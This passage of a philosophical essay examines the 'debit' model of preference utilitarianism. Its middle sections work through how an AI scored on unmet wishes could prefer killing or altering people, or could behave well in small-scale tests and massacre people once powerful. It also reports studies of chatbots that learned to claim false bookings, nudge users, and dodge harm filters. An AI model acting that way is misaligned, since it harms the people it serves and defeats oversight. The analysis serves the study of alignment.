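We can let the boy's debit lapse without letting Ana's lapse if someone kills her, since losing a wish and dying are different ways for a preference to end. If debits lapse when a wish is lost but not when the person dies, killing Ana scores −16, but erasing her first two wishes scores 0, the same as serving her. If debits lapse at death but not when a wish is lost, killing her scores 0 and erasing the two wishes scores −8. To rule out both ties, we would also have to distinguish the boy, who lost interest by himself, from Ana, whose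 wishes somebody else erased.

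## Does death cancel an unsatisfied preference or leave it unsatisfied for good?

Whether killing Ana clears her debits may depend on whether her wishes are conditional or categorical, a distinction Williams drew in "The Makropulos Case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) illustrates it with a woman who wants to die. She may still want food and clothes for as long as she lives, but these conditional desires give her no reason to live longer. A father's desire for his daughter to have a good start in life is categorical. He wants this whether or not he is there to see it, and it gives him a reason to live because he can look after her if he survives.

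If the woman dies before dinner, nothing has gone against her wishes, because she wanted dinner only if she was going to be alive. If the father dies and nobody looks after his daughter, what he wanted hasn't happened. So death plausibly cancels the woman's wish but not the father's, and it may be the reason his goes unsatisfied.

According to *Williams on immortality*, a set of Pomona College course notes, a person can satisfy some desires either by getting what she wants or by extinguishing the desire, but she can satisfy a categorical desire only by getting what she wants. Later notes from Pomona College give the example of wanting to avoid pain, which a person can do by living without pain or by being dead. Someone whose desires were all like this would be close to indifferent between living and dying. Calling a desire satisfied because its holder has died is a little odd, but the debit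 model scores cancelled and satisfied desires the same, at 0. The current count treats all desires like the desire to avoid pain, which is a mistake if Ana has any categorical desires.

### What death does to each of Ana's wishes

*Desires with Presuppositions* reports that McDaniel and Bradley compare conditional desires to conditional bets, which nobody wins or loses if the condition fails. But it is easy to mistake an unconditional desire for a conditional one. The paper gives the example of someone who wants tea, provided there is sugar. If there is no sugar, her desire is unsatisfied rather than cancelled, because she wanted tea with sugar and can't have it. One way to tell whether a desire is conditional is to ask the person who has it whether going without is bad from their point of view.

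We can therefore ask Ana whether it would matter that her book was unfinished if she died next month. If writing is just how she likes to spend her evenings, she may say no, and her death would cancel the wish. If she has something she wants to finish saying, her death would leave the wish unsatisfied for good. She might also care only that somebody finishes the book, in which case a friend could clear the debit after her death by completing it from her notes.

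Her wish to see her sister is harder to classify. She may want her sister's company while she is alive, which is a conditional desire. Or she may want to see her sister once more before she dies, in which case dying first is what she hoped to avoid.

A person's wish to go on living can't be conditional on her being alive, because a wish to be alive if she is alive could never be frustrated. Killing her frustrates her wish to go on living, whatever anyone does afterwards.

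Suppose that only Ana's wish to see her sister is conditional. If death cancels conditional wishes in the lasting count, killing Ana scores −(5 + 8) = −13 instead of −16, which is still much worse than serving her.

Williams, however, thought people want to live because of their categorical desires. If Ana wants to live only so that she can finish her book and see her sister, scoring her wish to live separately counts those two desires twice. Without the extra 8 for that wish, killing her scores at most 8 below serving her, which is no worse than neglecting her. Most people would probably deny that their wish to live amounts to a list of projects, but if Ana's does, the lasting count protects her much less.

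### Is anyone left to be badly off?

Some philosophers think that death cancels categorical desires too, because it leaves nobody to be badly off. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, since it hasn't come while we exist and we don't exist once it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a dead person, like a bag of concrete, has no welfare level at all, whereas a living person can have a level of zero while nothing good or bad is happening to her.

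Ernest Partridge argued on similar grounds that nobody can harm the dead. He thought an event can harm someone by thwarting her desire only if she still has the desire when the event happens. He accepted that we can wrong the dead, but denied that this harms them. On this view, a father's wish for his daughter may be a reason to help her, but he is no worse off if she falls ill after his death.

George Pitcher answered this kind of objection by placing the harm within the father's lifetime. If the daughter is going to fall ill after her father dies, it is already true while he is alive that she won't have the happy childhood he wants for her. On Pitcher's view, he is worse off during the years when he has that desire, although he doesn't know it. Pitcher's defenders deny that this requires causes to work backwards in time, because the illness doesn't alter the father's earlier life. It only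 makes something true that conflicts with what he wanted. David Velleman rejects the proposal because we normally think that how well off someone is now depends on how things are now, not on her relation to the future.

If Pitcher is right, Ana's debits don't have to continue after her death. They belong to the years when she had the wishes, and killing her makes it true that she had debits in those years. This would also change the running total, because on Pitcher's view a wish to finish the book some day is satisfied all along if she is going to finish it and frustrated all along if she isn't. Satisfying the wish would then add no debit for the wait, while killing her would add one for every year she wanted to finish.

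The definition of satisfaction also counts against the claim that death clears every debit. If a new bridge can satisfy Ruth's wish while she is abroad and unaware of it, we need a further reason to think it matters whether she is abroad or dead. David Boonin gives a case where the difference seems small. Alice wants her ashes scattered at the top of her favourite mountain, but after she dies her husband flushes them down the toilet. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) uses the case to explain how a desire theory can count the husband's act as a harm to Alice, since it makes false something she wanted to be true.

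Someone unmoved by Alice's case can still think that killing Ana harms her, because the husband acts when Alice no longer exists, whereas a killer acts on a living person who wants to stay alive. The killing therefore arguably meets Partridge's requirement that the event happen while the person has the desire. (This depends on when death occurs. Joel Feinberg, following Barbara Levenbook, defined it as the first moment at which the person doesn't exist, which would be just too late to meet the requirement.) So even a good argument against posthumous harm wouldn't show that killing Ana cancels her wish to live.

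### Desires that people outgrow

Outgrown desires look like better evidence that debits lapse. Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Since the dead don't care about anything, it can seem to follow that we have no reason to fulfil their desires either. Luper argues in *Past Desires and the Dead* that this reasoning equivocates and that Parfit isn't committed to its conclusion. The equivocation may lie in the phrase "no longer care", which describes both a person who has turned against an old wish and a person who kept the wish until she died.

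Parfit defended the possibility of posthumous harm by pointing out that people want some things whether or not they will go on wanting them. In one of his examples, which Asker recounts, the young Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet when he grew up, even if he no longer wanted it by then. A young man who died still wanting to be a poet may have lost something, though it would be strange to tell the adult Parfit that he owed it to his younger self to write poems.

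Asker tests the difference with the example of Andy, who wants exactly one poem recited at his eightieth birthday party. He first wants Maya Angelou's "Still I Rise", but after careful thought he changes his mind and wants her "On Aging" instead. Each time, he wants the poem recited regardless of what he wants on the day. A few days before the party, he has a stroke that leaves him unable to have any desires about poetry.

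It seems clear that the family should recite "On Aging". But the current count gives them no reason to, because Andy wants neither poem on his birthday. The lasting count doesn't help either, because it includes both wishes, and if they are equally strong, reciting either poem satisfies one and frustrates the other. To get the right answer, we need a rule that drops the wish Andy gave up and keeps the one he lost because of the stroke.

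Asker defends a principle of this kind. An event harms someone if she wants something to be true, the event makes it false, and she won't abandon the desire before the time it concerns. Abandoning a desire means changing one's mind, and neither a stroke nor death involves that. If debits lapse only when people abandon their desires, the boy who wanted to drive trains has no debit at forty, while Ana still has hers if someone kills her. So cases of outgrown desires don't support the idea that death cancels debits.

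Asker supports the principle by comparing desires with promises and wills. If A unconditionally promises to display B's artwork and B later says not to bother, the promise no longer binds A. Similarly, a new will replaces an old one. Wills also show how dying differs from a change of mind, because a person's death brings their will into force.

Parfit's case of a nineteenth-century Russian seems to be evidence against the comparison. A young socialist who expects to inherit land wants to give it to the poor. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise not to let him keep the land. By the time he inherits, he has lost his ideals and asks her to let him keep it. Many people think she should refuse. Asker's explanation is that it would be better for the poor to have the land. If the man had first wanted to keep the land and later wanted to give it away, few people would think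 his wife should hold him to his earlier wish.

Boonin thinks it arbitrary to discount the desires people abandon but not those they lose involuntarily. He would count both, and say that frustrating an abandoned desire can make someone's life as a whole go worse without making the rest of it go worse. That works well enough for someone who is alive and wants something else. It doesn't help Andy's family, because after the stroke both poems affect how well his desires are satisfied over his life as a whole, and neither affects how well they are satisfied for the rest of it.

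Douglas Portmore also objects that if a man keeps switching between two poems for his funeral, it seems arbitrary to count only the one he happened to want when he died. He adds that if someone works towards a goal for decades and then drops it because of a sudden infatuation, it is hard to believe that the old desire counts for nothing. Asker replies that the principle only gives a sufficient condition for harm, so it leaves open whether frustrating an abandoned desire is also a harm. Also requiring the desire to be long-standing and stable would deal with the case of the man who keeps switching.

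This is a fair reply for someone who only wants to show that posthumous harm is possible. It doesn't help someone designing a count, because a count has to give every preference a score. If the decades-old goal gets 0, Portmore's objection applies in full. If it gets more than 0, then some outgrown desires still count, and we need to know which ones and how much.

### Desires that somebody else removes

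Asker's examples of involuntary loss are accidents of nature, but the distinction also applies to changes other people cause. If the helper erases Ana's two wishes by surgery, she hasn't reconsidered them, much like Andy after his stroke. Her wishes should stay on the account, so erasing them scores −8. If the helper instead shows her that a better book on the same subject has just come out, and she decides to write about something else, she has changed her mind for a reason. Her old wish can lapse, even though the helper prompted the change.

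Many cases fall between these two. The helper could flatter Ana, wear her down, or control what she reads until the book seems pointless. Asker concedes that the line is blurred even when nobody interferes, since many desires come and go subconsciously and depend on outside influences. Waiting for Ana to object won't work either, because if the helper succeeds, she won't want the book any more.

Some desire theorists exclude desires that people acquire through a suspect process. One could likewise discount the loss of a desire through such a process. The marshmallow craving that the trickster induced would have no claim, so reversing the trick would sacrifice nothing. Ana's wish to finish the book arose in the ordinary way, so it would keep its claim if she lost it through a suspect process. Together, these rules explain why removing a craving can be a kindness without implying that removing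 a desire always clears the debit. They still leave hard cases, such as a woman who learns exactly how someone changed her and is glad of the change.

A wish can also depend on the person staying alive without depending on her continuing to have it. Asker describes a Buddhist who wants to be a Buddhist in old age even if she would by then prefer not to be. If she dies young, the wish plausibly lapses, since she never reaches old age. If someone brainwashes her out of her religion and she lives to be ninety, the wish is frustrated. So even if death would cancel a desire, it doesn't follow that other people may remove it.

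The helper could combine the two methods by first making all of Ana's wishes conditional on her survival and then killing her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether people could protect themselves from death in a similar way, by giving up every desire that death might thwart. Instead of wanting her project to succeed, a person would want it to succeed if she lives on. The objection is that death also prevents people from having and fulfilling new desires, and avoiding all the desires that would have benefited her would be as bad as the harm she wanted to escape. But on the debit model, fulfilling a new desire is no benefit, so she would lose nothing. Whether Ana's death leaves any debit depends on whether her original wishes lapsed when the helper altered them.

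### Debits that death prevents

Now suppose that none of Ana's debits lapse, however she loses her wishes. Killing her then leaves the full debit of 16 on the lasting count. But suppose also that if she lives, she will form 100 more wishes, each of strength 1, and 20 of them will never be satisfied. Assume that her wish to live counts as satisfied if she lives out a normal life.

| What the helper does | Her three present wishes | Her 100 further wishes | Lasting count |
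|---|---|---|---|
| Serves her | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Kills her | −16 | None form | −16 |

Killing her scores better, even though the account still includes every wish she ever had. The 80 wishes she would have satisfied make no difference. On the credit model, serving her would score 16 + 80 − 20 = 76 and killing her would score −16.

The usual explanation of why death is bad for someone, that her life would have been better overall had she lived longer, gives the wrong result when combined with the debit model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by 5 bad ones. Her death is bad for her because the good years she misses outweigh the bad. But on the debit model, wishes that form and are satisfied in the good years add nothing, while any that are never satisfied count against living.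 Only the wishes she already has can count against her death. McMahan observes that the debit view allows for ill-being and a neutral state but not for positive well-being, and he takes this as a reason to reject the model altogether.

This can make it better to kill someone with a long life ahead of her than someone with a short one. Divide Ana's wish to live into wishes for particular years again. Suppose she has 40 years left, wants each of them with a strength of 0.2, and would add 0.5 a year in unmet wishes. Killing her scores −(8 + 40 × 0.2) = −16, and serving her scores −(40 × 0.5) = −20, as before. If she had only 20 years left, killing her would score −12 and serving her would score −10, so the helper should let her live. In general, if she has $n$ years left, wants each with strength $a$, and would add $d$ a year in lasting debits, killing her scores better when

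$$(d - a)\,n > 8$$

Here 8 is the combined strength of her other two wishes. If $d$ is greater than $a$, a long enough future will satisfy this condition. A person who wants each coming year more than she would mind that year's frustrations is safe, but the debit model doesn't guarantee that everyone is like this.

The helper may have even better options. He could get Ana the time to finish her book, pay for her sister's visit, and then kill her before she forms many new wishes. If she hasn't formed any by then, the only debit is the 8 for her wish to live. Or he could satisfy her present wishes and leave her alive but unable to form new ones, which scores 0, the highest possible score, without removing any preferences.

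This reason for killing Ana can hold even if debits outlast death. If debits lapsed at death, killing her would score 0 and tie with serving her even if all her future wishes were going to be satisfied. If they don't lapse, killing her scores better only when her future frustrations add up to more than the 16 her death would leave. If 10 of the 100 wishes had been going to fail instead of 20, serving her would have scored −10, which is better than killing her. Counting the unsatisfied wishes of the dead therefore stops the helper from clearing Ana's debits by killing her, but he may still do better by killing her before she acquires new ones.

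One could try to block this by counting only the wishes that Ana already has or will have whatever the helper does. Her 100 further wishes exist only if she lives, so they wouldn't count, leaving 0 for serving her and −16 for killing her. Singer's prior existence version similarly restricts which people count, and McMahan agrees with him that it is unacceptable for it to give no preference-based reason against creating someone whose every desire will be frustrated. Restricting which wishes count causes the same problem within a single life. If the helper injected Ana with a craving that nobody could satisfy, the craving would exist only because of the injection, so it wouldn't count against what he did.

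## How would a debit objective lead an AI to kill or alter people?

A company might well build a machine to look after Ana, with no intention of killing her, and score it by the unmet wishes that people still hold. This score combines the debit model with the current count. Serving Ana, killing her and erasing her first two wishes would all score 0 but, as with Ruth's bridge, the tie breaks once some methods are more likely to work than others.

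### From a tie to a choice

Ana's wish to finish her book has a strength of 5, her wish to see her sister 3, and her wish to go on living 8. Suppose an attempt to serve her works 90% of the time. When it fails she gets neither the book nor the visit, which leaves 8 points unmet. The expected score of serving her is

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-8) = -0.8$$

If the system can kill Ana with certainty, doing so has an expected score of 0, so the system kills her. The table compares the options under three scores, each based only on the wishes Ana holds afterwards. The last column gives the share of those wishes that are satisfied, weighted by strength.

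| What the system does | Debit score | Credit score | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to serve her | −0.8 | 14.4 | 95% |
| Kills her | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Erases the first two wishes | 0 | 8 | 100% |
| Leaves both wishes unmet | −8 | 0 | 50% |

Making service more reliable narrows the gap in the debit column but can't close it. With a 99% chance of success, serving Ana scores −0.08, which is still below 0. The debit score never rises above 0, so success can't offset even a tiny risk of failure. On the credit score, a successful attempt scores 16 and a failed one scores 0, so serving Ana beats killing her at any chance of success and beats erasing her wishes at any chance above 50%.

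Killing can fail too. If a failed attempt leaves Ana as she was, it costs the same 8 points as failed service, and the system picks whichever method is more likely to work. (A failed attempt would probably also leave her with a strong new wish to have the system switched off.)

The cost of serving Ana matters as well. Suppose the money needed to serve her could instead fix her neighbour's roof, a repair he wants with a strength of 3. Even if serving Ana is certain to work, the roof stays broken and the score is −3. If the system kills her and repairs the roof, the score is 0.

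Serving Ana also scores worse than killing her because wishes take time to satisfy. If her score is measured after one year and the book needs two, her wish to finish it is still unmet. When she finishes, she will want a publisher, and then readers. Living people nearly always want something they don't yet have, so Ana's score will be somewhat below 0 at almost any moment. Once she is dead, it stays at 0 without further work.

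### When other people object

Ana's sister presumably wants her alive, and if the system kills Ana, that wish becomes a debit. This protects Ana only while the system's reach is limited. Suppose there are $N$ people. Each has unmet wishes of strength $u$ however well the system serves them, and each wants every other person alive with strength $a$. If the system kills $k$ of them, the survivors' debits come to

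$$D(k) = (N - k)(u + ak)$$

With $N = 100$, $u = 0.8$ and $a = 0.1$, the debits are 80 if the system kills nobody. Killing one person raises them to 89.1, and killing fifty raises them to 290. But killing all hundred brings them to 0, because nobody is left with unmet preferences. Killing reduces the debits below 80 only if the system kills more than 92 people.

A system with the power to kill only a few people would therefore have a reason to leave them alone, and it would look well behaved in any test that kept its powers small. With the same objective, it would choose differently once it could kill nearly everyone. The example assumes that scoring happens only at the end. If debits accumulated during the killing, a slow massacre could add more debits than it prevented, so the system would need to act quickly.

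### Altering people instead

If the makers forbid killing, or the system has no way to do it, erasing Ana's two wishes still scores 0. This may even be easier than killing her, since her sister has less reason to object if Ana is alive and content.

Ana's objection to being altered would not protect her other wishes, because the system can erase the objection too. A commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai's post about this kind of AI, argued that nobody can make people's preferences fit the universe by adjusting them if people prefer not to be adjusted. But suppose Ana wants to keep her wishes as they are, with a strength of 20. If the system erases her wishes for the book and the visit but leaves this one, it scores −20. If it erases this one too, it scores 0. The current count includes the wish only if the system leaves it in place, so a stronger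 wish gives the system more reason to erase it along with the others.

Another commenter thought the danger was small because there are probably strong limits on how far people can be persuaded. Someone replied that the AI would then modify people physically. Someone else suggested a heavy penalty for deaths, and a further commenter asked about freezing people to preserve their lives. If frozen people have no current preferences, the AI could disregard them completely without killing anyone. They might keep their preferences, as people presumably do while asleep, but the example shows how a rule against one way of eliminating preferences can leave another open.

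Ana can form new wishes as long as she is alive, so erasing two wishes is only a temporary solution. The system could keep removing wishes as they appear, or take away her ability to form any. It could also use something like Forrester's desire machine to make her want whatever happens. Every later wish would then be satisfied as soon as she had it, and her score would stay at 0 for the rest of her life.

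### Scoring the share of wishes satisfied

Scoring the percentage of existing preferences that are satisfied would still reward removing preferences. This score rises as the system serves people, up to a maximum of 100%, but it also rises when the system erases unmet preferences. Erasing Ana's two unmet wishes leaves only her wish to live, which is satisfied, so her score goes from 50% to 100% though the system has fulfilled neither wish.

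Killing can also raise the percentage when there is more than one person. Suppose Omar has wishes with a total strength of 10, of which 9 points are satisfied, and has no wishes about Ana. Together they start at 17 out of 26, or 65%. Trying to satisfy Ana's two unsatisfied wishes, with a 90% chance of success, gives an expected share of 93%. Killing her leaves only Omar, at 90%, which is lower, but killing her would score higher if the chance of success fell below 80%. Erasing the two wishes gives 17 out of 18, or 94%, which beats trying to satisfy them even at a 90% chance of success.

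Adding satisfied wishes also raises the percentage, a fault the debit score doesn't have. If the system gave Omar new wishes with a combined strength of 200, all as easy to grant as Kate's wish for a red tree, and granted them, the percentage would rise to 96%, but Ana would still have neither her book nor her visit.

If everyone is dead, the share of satisfied preferences is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so whoever writes the program has to choose a score for an empty world. If they choose 100%, on the grounds that no preference is unsatisfied, the system can get the top score by killing everyone. If they choose 0%, the system scores higher by keeping somebody alive, but one person whose preferences are all satisfied is enough to score 100%.

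### DanielLC's question and Dai's AI

People who discuss utilitarianism online noticed the problem long before anyone could build such a system. DanielLC's question of 2007, whether it would be easier to change people's preferences than the universe, doesn't depend on the debit model. It arises for any theory that asks only whether the two coincide. Dai's version is more specific, because he gave his AI a formula to maximise. In slightly different notation, it is

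$$U(w) = \sum_{p \in P(w)} u_p(w)$$

Here $w$ is a whole history of the world, $P(w)$ is the set of people who exist in it, and $u_p(w)$ is how good that history is according to person $p$'s preferences. The AI's choices affect who belongs to $P(w)$ and what those people want, so it can raise the total by changing whose preferences are counted, as well as by giving people what they want. Dai first suggested fixing this by counting only people who exist when the AI decides, but that has its own difficulties.

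In Dai's example, the AI kills everyone to replace them with people who are easier to satisfy. The formula covers all of history, so the victims remain in $P(w)$ after they die, and their frustrated wishes can still lower the total. Killing them raises the total only if the replacements add more than the deaths subtract. This is Hart's objection to Singer on a larger scale, and it relies on the credit model. If the AI couldn't create anyone, it would not have this reason to kill.

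Dai's AI might replace people with a large population of easily pleased ones, but an AI with a debit objective that uses the current count would not need replacements and might leave the world empty. Killing people removes their debits, and the score reaches its maximum as soon as nobody is left with an unmet wish. New people could only lower the score, so the AI would also have a reason to prevent births. If the objective covered animals' preferences, the AI would have the same reason to remove animals.

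Dai's formula doesn't specify where the zero of each person's utility lies. If the zero is the same as in the debit model, replacements add nothing. But the victims' debits also stay in the formula's sum, so killing Ana would gain nothing unless it prevented larger debits later. Turning Dai's example into the debit AI requires changing both the zero and the rule that victims' debits still count after they die.

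### What developers train current models on

Developers don't train current language models on a literal sum of human preferences. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), they usually train a model on a large body of text first, then fine-tune it, often using a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer. They now also use artificial data based on written specifications of how the model should behave, but human feedback is still central.

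The second model scores responses, not whether Ana finishes her book, and its score doesn't rise when fewer people have unmet wishes. The usual data also don't settle whether the debit model or the credit model is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that methods of this kind commonly assume that a person chooses option $c$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta U(c))$, where $U(c)$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves these probabilities unchanged, so people's choices between responses can't show where zero lies, just as Ruth's choices couldn't.

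Like Ana's helper, a system trained on feedback can influence the people whose reactions supply its score, so it may be able to raise the score by changing them. Several experiments have tested whether this happens.

### Recommenders that move their users

The closest match to the current count is a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle and measured engagement by how well the chosen items matched that direction. What the system showed users also affected their later preferences. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around certain directions, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences had moved there.

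They then compared a recommender that optimized only for immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to earn a higher score. Here the score was engagement over the whole interaction. The columns below show how the content scored by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

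| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The second recommender scored higher by the preferences it had helped to produce and lower by the ones users had started with. Nobody had instructed it to change users. It was trained on a score based on their current preferences and could affect those preferences, which was enough to produce this result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal example of the same incentive, in which an AI that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 points at first but gains 100 at each later step, by his new preferences.

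The simulation shows that the incentive can have this effect, but not how often it does. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a system trained this way would act on the incentive, and they say real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways. In the model, a "preference" is also just whatever drives someone's choice at a given moment, which is much less than Ana's wish to finish her book.

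### Chatbots that nudge their users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one of their settings, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had gone through, which is like showing Ruth a doctored photograph of her bridge. Sometimes it cast doubt on whether the user should take the trip, such as by mentioning the weather in New York. That is close to talking Ana out of her wish, since the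 chatbot had failed to book the trip and tried to make the user want it less.

The researchers tried to stop the lying by having another model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The chatbot stopped learning to claim false bookings, but learned instead to nudge users away from booking, a subtler tactic that the filter was worse at catching. Similarly, a ban on killing would leave a debit optimiser free to alter people.

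In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges while giving other users appropriate advice. Its average behaviour would therefore reveal little. But the model was mostly telling people what they wanted to hear, which it can do without changing what they want.

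Williams and colleagues didn't experiment on real users, partly because exposing people to such a system raises ethical problems. Real people might be harder to fool. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studies models optimised to win over simulated audiences, raises the same possibility, since real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. The experiments with longer conversations also give some reason for caution, because training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't make the behaviour significantly worse than training over one or two. Williams and colleagues think better training methods would change this, but they haven't shown it.

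### Evidence from real people

Later studies have looked at real users, though none trained a system to change what they wanted. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people in total. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make its behaviour towards the user more or less relationship-seeking. In the larger trial, they assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

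In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions also left people sadder when conversations ended and increased their intention to seek AI companionship. The four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health.

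This is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can affect what people want. However, the researchers chose the behaviour, so the trial doesn't show that a system would learn it from a score. The users also came away wanting more, which is the opposite of erasing Ana's wishes. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very effective at satisfying wants it helped to create. A system scored on use might benefit from creating wants, but a system with a debit objective would have no reason to do so.

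Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, lead her to make value judgements that weren't really her own, or have her act against her values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Training on those ratings alone could therefore reinforce the behaviour. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what happened to the person afterwards.

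A system can also skew its own feedback without changing anybody's preferences. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a model that gave better answers when it included a particular bias. Another language model, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers, and training on those rankings amplified the bias.

Evidence from social media is older and involves far more people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. Expressed emotions are not the same as preferences, though, and some preferences seem fairly stable. For *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI should behave, and 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. That is mildly reassuring, although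 the question covered only one subject and nobody had been trying to change their answers.

### How far this is from killing

All of this evidence concerns influence over people who stay alive. None of the experiments gave a system a way to remove its users, and most of the scores would have given it little reason to, because a dead user doesn't click on anything or give a thumbs-up. Engagement is closer to the credit model, because the system needs users to be there in order to score.

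The argument that a debit optimiser would kill people therefore rests on the arithmetic of its score and on the assumptions that the system ranks outcomes by that score and can carry out its choice. The experiments support the narrower claim that training on people's reactions can produce systems that change those reactions in ways nobody intended.

The number of open complaints at a company is a score closer to the debit model. If the company closes complaints that nobody is pursuing, the number falls equally whether staff solve a customer's problem or the customer gives up or dies. A system told to minimise that number could do well by discouraging people from complaining, and its score would not get worse if they stopped being customers.

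## Is a satisfied preference worth no more than having none?

The debit model gives satisfied preferences a value of 0, so a life's score can't rise above 0. Someone who gets everything she ever wants therefore does no better than someone who never exists, and a single unmet wish puts her below. By much the same reasoning, a company with no customers would be the best in town because it has no open complaints. The limit of 0 applies to both the lasting count and the current count, so it doesn't depend on whether debits lapse.

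### The happy child's small debit

Singer's serious objection to his own model was that even a very happy child will have a few unmet preferences. Under the model, the best life anyone can realistically hope for still leaves a small debit. It would therefore be wrong, other things being equal, to have any child, and it would have been better if nobody had been born.

The debit model also gives odd results when used to compare two lives. Suppose Clara's preferences have a combined strength of 1,000, and the ones she satisfies account for 990 of that. Hugo's preferences have a combined strength of 5, and he satisfies none of them. Clara scores −10 and Hugo −5, so on this model Hugo has the better life, even though he wanted very little and got none of it. On the credit model, Clara scores 980 and Hugo −5.

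Fehige accepts that no world can be better than an empty one. David Benatar argues separately that coming into existence is always a harm, because of an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. Knutsson (2019) also quotes his view that the quality of human life is "actually quite awful" and that biases lead most people to badly overrate their own lives. The debit model doesn't depend on this claim about the quality of life, because it ranks nonexistence above any life with one unmet wish, even if nearly every life goes well.

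The conclusion is less drastic in practice than it sounds, because it compares a life only with its absence and leaves out other people's preferences. If a couple want a child with a strength of 10, and the child will leave lifetime debits of 4, then having the child raises the score by 6. It also doesn't follow that the child should later wish to die. She will probably want to go on living by then, and death would frustrate that wish, so a life can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting. Still, the model implies that a couple who only mildly want a child ought not to have one, however happy the child would be, and most people will find that hard to believe.

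In the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer thought the ledger was inadequate as it stood but that an added stipulation might save it. For instance, we could stipulate that a life has no debit if the person satisfies at least 90% of her preferences. The happy child would then score 0, and it would no longer be wrong to have her. But nothing in the idea of a debit explains why the last 10% can go unsatisfied without creating one, and a score of 0 still makes her life no better than not existing.

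### Three universes

In the third edition, Singer compares universes. In the Nonsentient Universe, sentient life never exists. The Peopled Universe contains several billion self-aware beings who enjoy love and friendship, do meaningful work, bring up children and write works as good as Shakespeare's. They prevent or relieve many forms of suffering, but they are mortal and can't satisfy all their desires. In the Happy Sheep Universe, the only sentient beings are sheep, which have plenty of grass and die swiftly and painlessly once their offspring are mature.

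With some invented totals for the strength of the preferences in each, the two models score them as follows:

| Universe | Satisfied | Frustrated | Credit score | Debit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peopled | 950 | 50 | 900 | −50 |
| Happy Sheep | 98 | 2 | 96 | −2 |
| Nonsentient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kazez points out in *The Empty Universe* that the Peopled Universe ranks first if each satisfied preference is a positive good, because people have many more preferences than sheep. On the debit view, the Nonsentient Universe ranks first. With these figures, the sheep universe also ranks above the Peopled Universe, because sheep have fewer preferences that can go unsatisfied.

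Both inhabited universes seemed obviously better to Singer than the empty one, though he doubted that any argument would persuade someone who disagreed. (He added that the Peopled Universe isn't ours, which may contain more misery than happiness.) One possible argument is that we would rather live in the Peopled Universe than not live at all. R. M. Hare argued similarly about abortion. He was glad that his parents hadn't aborted him, so he thought that, other things being equal, we shouldn't abort a fetus that would develop into someone who enjoys being alive. Singer replied that Hare's gladness is that of someone who already exists. If we imagine ourselves in the place of existing people, we find preferences to satisfy, but a merely possible person has none yet, and the debit model gives us no reason to create any.

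Singer admits that a preference utilitarian could hold that the empty universe is as good as the Peopled one, and blame our reluctance to agree on an evolved instinct to reproduce and care for our young. (On the debit model the empty universe would be slightly better, because the people die with some desires unmet.) This suspicion is reasonable, but it is hard to apply it only to that reluctance. Evolution presumably also explains why we hate pain and mind being thwarted, and the debit model depends on the judgement that frustration is bad. A debit theorist who dismisses our reluctance because it evolved therefore needs a reason to trust our dislike of frustration.

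### Smart's ruler

Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, made a similar argument earlier against a different theory. The philosopher Karl Popper had proposed that we aim for the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Since some suffering is certain if people live out their lives, Popper's principle would make it the ruler's duty to use the weapon. Smart drew the same conclusion about single murders, since even a stabbing would usually spare the victim more suffering from toothache and illness than it caused.

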